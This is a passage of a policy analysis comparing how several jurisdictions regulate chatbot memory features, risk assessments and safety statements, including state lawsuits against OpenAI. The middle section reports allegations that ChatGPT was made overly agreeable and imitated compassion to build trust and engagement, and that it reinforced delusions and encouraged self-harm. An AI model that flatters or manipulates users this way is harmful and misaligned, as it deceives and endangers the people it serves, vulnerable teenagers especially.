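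Suppose a general chatbot that can search the web has 50 million monthly users in each jurisdiction, which in South Korea would be nearly the whole population. The operator adds a long-term memory that is on by default and keeps personal facts for a year.

In the EU, the operator must decide whether memory is likely to have a critical impact on the risks it has already identified. The operator should probably decide that it is, because the feature stores health details about millions of people and may deepen some users' attachment to the chatbot. The Commission may see this decision only after the launch. Whether the update needs an assessment also depends on how the EU counts users. If it counts only people who use web search, and 40 million of the 50 million do, the service falls below the threshold and the update needs no assessment under this part of the DSA.

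The UK duty applies more clearly, since a memory feature for 50 million people is a significant change on any ordinary reading. However, the new assessment would cover only some of the risks. It should cover a chatbot that remembers a fifteen-year-old's wish to lose weight and keeps bringing it up, because the Act protects children from content that promotes eating disorders. It would not cover a mention of a woman's depression appearing on a screen that her colleague can see, since that is neither illegal content nor aimed at a child. The operator would need a data protection assessment for that risk, like the one Snap had to rewrite.

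In South Korea, adding memory to a general chatbot would create almost no new legal duties. The operator must already tell people that the service uses generative AI, and memory alone does not make the chatbot high-impact AI. It might become high-impact AI if the operator used those memories to help a bank decide who gets a loan.

Under China's rules, a chatbot's treatment depends on how it uses memory. A service that recalls which programming language a user prefers may remain exempt as a work assistant. If it asks a user every evening how she is coping with her divorce, it is offering continuing emotional interaction, and the operator would have to file an assessment because its user count is far above the threshold. Many general chatbots do both, and the rules provide no clear way to separate the two uses.

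Adding memory could also change the service's legal status in the United States. California defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, which is much easier for a chatbot that remembers the last conversation. New York's definition covers chatbots that keep information from earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. An operator that adds memory and then has the chatbot ask "Are you feeling better today?" could meet all three New York conditions, even if it doesn't call its product a companion.

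A sensible operator would write one assessment covering all these harms before the launch, even where no law requires it. This would take less work than writing five separate ones, because the reviewers need most of the same facts for each.

A rule that requires a new assessment before a significant change is less useful when nobody expects the change to be significant. OpenAI's tests of the April 2025 GPT-4o update mostly looked good, so the company might well have decided that it didn't need a new assessment. The UK duty also doesn't clearly apply when a supplier retrains a rented model without telling the operator, because the operator hasn't changed anything. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring suppliers to notify operators.

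### When a safety statement becomes a liability

A company can also be sued over what it has said about safety. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they rely on existing consumer protection laws and accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to adequately disclose known risks.

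The states also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They allege that it then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans" in a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

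The two halves of Bird's sentence make different legal claims. To show that a chatbot caused a suicide, a family has to separate the effect of the conversations from everything else in the person's life. A state alleging deception generally has to prove that the company said something likely to mislead consumers about something important to them. It usually doesn't have to prove that any particular person relied on the statement or was harmed.

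Suppose the operator of the memory feature writes on its help page that the chatbot never stores health information about teenagers, but its own tests find that the chatbot does so in 3% of teenagers' conversations. The page is false even if no teenager has been harmed, and the test report that the safety team wrote to fix the problem could become the state's best evidence. An update can also make a true statement false. If a new version started storing such information, the company would have to correct the feature or the page.

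OpenAI answered that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and cited parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections in the model. It said that no system can be perfect and promised to keep working with experts. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

A suit against OpenAI doesn't protect people who use a competitor's chatbot, so the point about other companies is a fair policy argument, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people. A court might treat a phrase like "industry-leading" as boasting that consumers aren't expected to take literally. A specific promise, such as one that reviewers look at every serious warning sign, would be easier to test and therefore riskier to make.

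This could push companies to say less, or to make promises too vague to prove false. But saying less has its own risk, because the states also object to what OpenAI allegedly left out. The safest statement is probably a precise one that includes its limits, such as how many minors in every hundred the age system misses, and when and how that was measured.

The plaintiffs seek civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also seek to restrict the development of self-improving models until the models can be shown to align with human values. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) also reports allegations about hacking. These demands go well beyond correcting a false sentence on a help page, and a state court may be reluctant to grant them under a consumer protection law.

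The states' approach has worked against Meta, which reached an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the suits against OpenAI (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, while eight, seven of them Republicans, have sued OpenAI. A settlement with OpenAI would also leave open whether its statements were unlawful, which is what other operators most need to know.

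### Do these duties produce only paperwork?

One reason to doubt the value of compulsory risk assessments is that companies assess their own products. A company also decides which changes are significant, and often knows that nobody will read its assessment for months. Its lawyers may care more about whether the document looks complete than whether it leads to a safer feature.

The UK law makes this incentive worse in one respect. A company must reduce the risks of harm that it identified in its latest assessment, and for harmful content that the law does not list by name, its duty to protect children covers only the kinds it identified there. A team that looks less carefully may therefore have less work to do. The law requires assessments to be "suitable and sufficient", but a regulator can enforce that only after discovering what the team overlooked.

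Some of the evidence supports the sceptics. The law firm Wiggin reports that Ofcom reviewed 104 records of risk assessments and found that 69, about two thirds, did not name the person responsible for online safety. Naming someone is easy, so companies that left it out may have been careless with the harder parts too. X's yearly reports to the EU never mentioned Grok, and Snap kept the same wrong risk rating through four versions of its assessment.

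Even a bad document gives a regulator evidence. Without Snap's written assessments, the ICO would have had to use memories and emails to reconstruct what the company knew about teenagers. A missing name also helps Ofcom decide which companies to look at first. Ofcom praised one large provider for giving its executives monthly safety reports.

Ofcom has also fined platforms that failed to protect users from illegal content and pornography, according to Woodhouse. Wiggin's *Risk Assessments* reports that, as companies prepared their second yearly assessments, Ofcom told them to put "safety by design front and centre". The fines show that Ofcom enforces the law, but nobody has yet published a comparison of how common harm was before and after the assessments began, so it is unclear whether users are safer.

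The clearest evidence that such rules can change products comes from China. Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest AI apps, had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026. Both closed their user-built personas around the day the new rules took effect, after about ten days' notice, and Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. Millions of people used these features, so the companies probably saw the rules as more than paperwork.

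It is less clear that users are safer as a result. Some lost companions they had talked to every day for two years, or personas modelled on dead relatives, with very little time to prepare. ByteDance directed users of its Doubao app to Maoxiang, another of its apps, built for chatting with personas. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy still said only that the app "may" require age verification, and that smaller apps kept their personas running. It also notes that the official assessment doesn't score emotional dependence separately, although preventing it is one of the rules' main purposes. A provincial official who reads only the form could approve a companion app without learning how many of its users are emotionally dependent on it.
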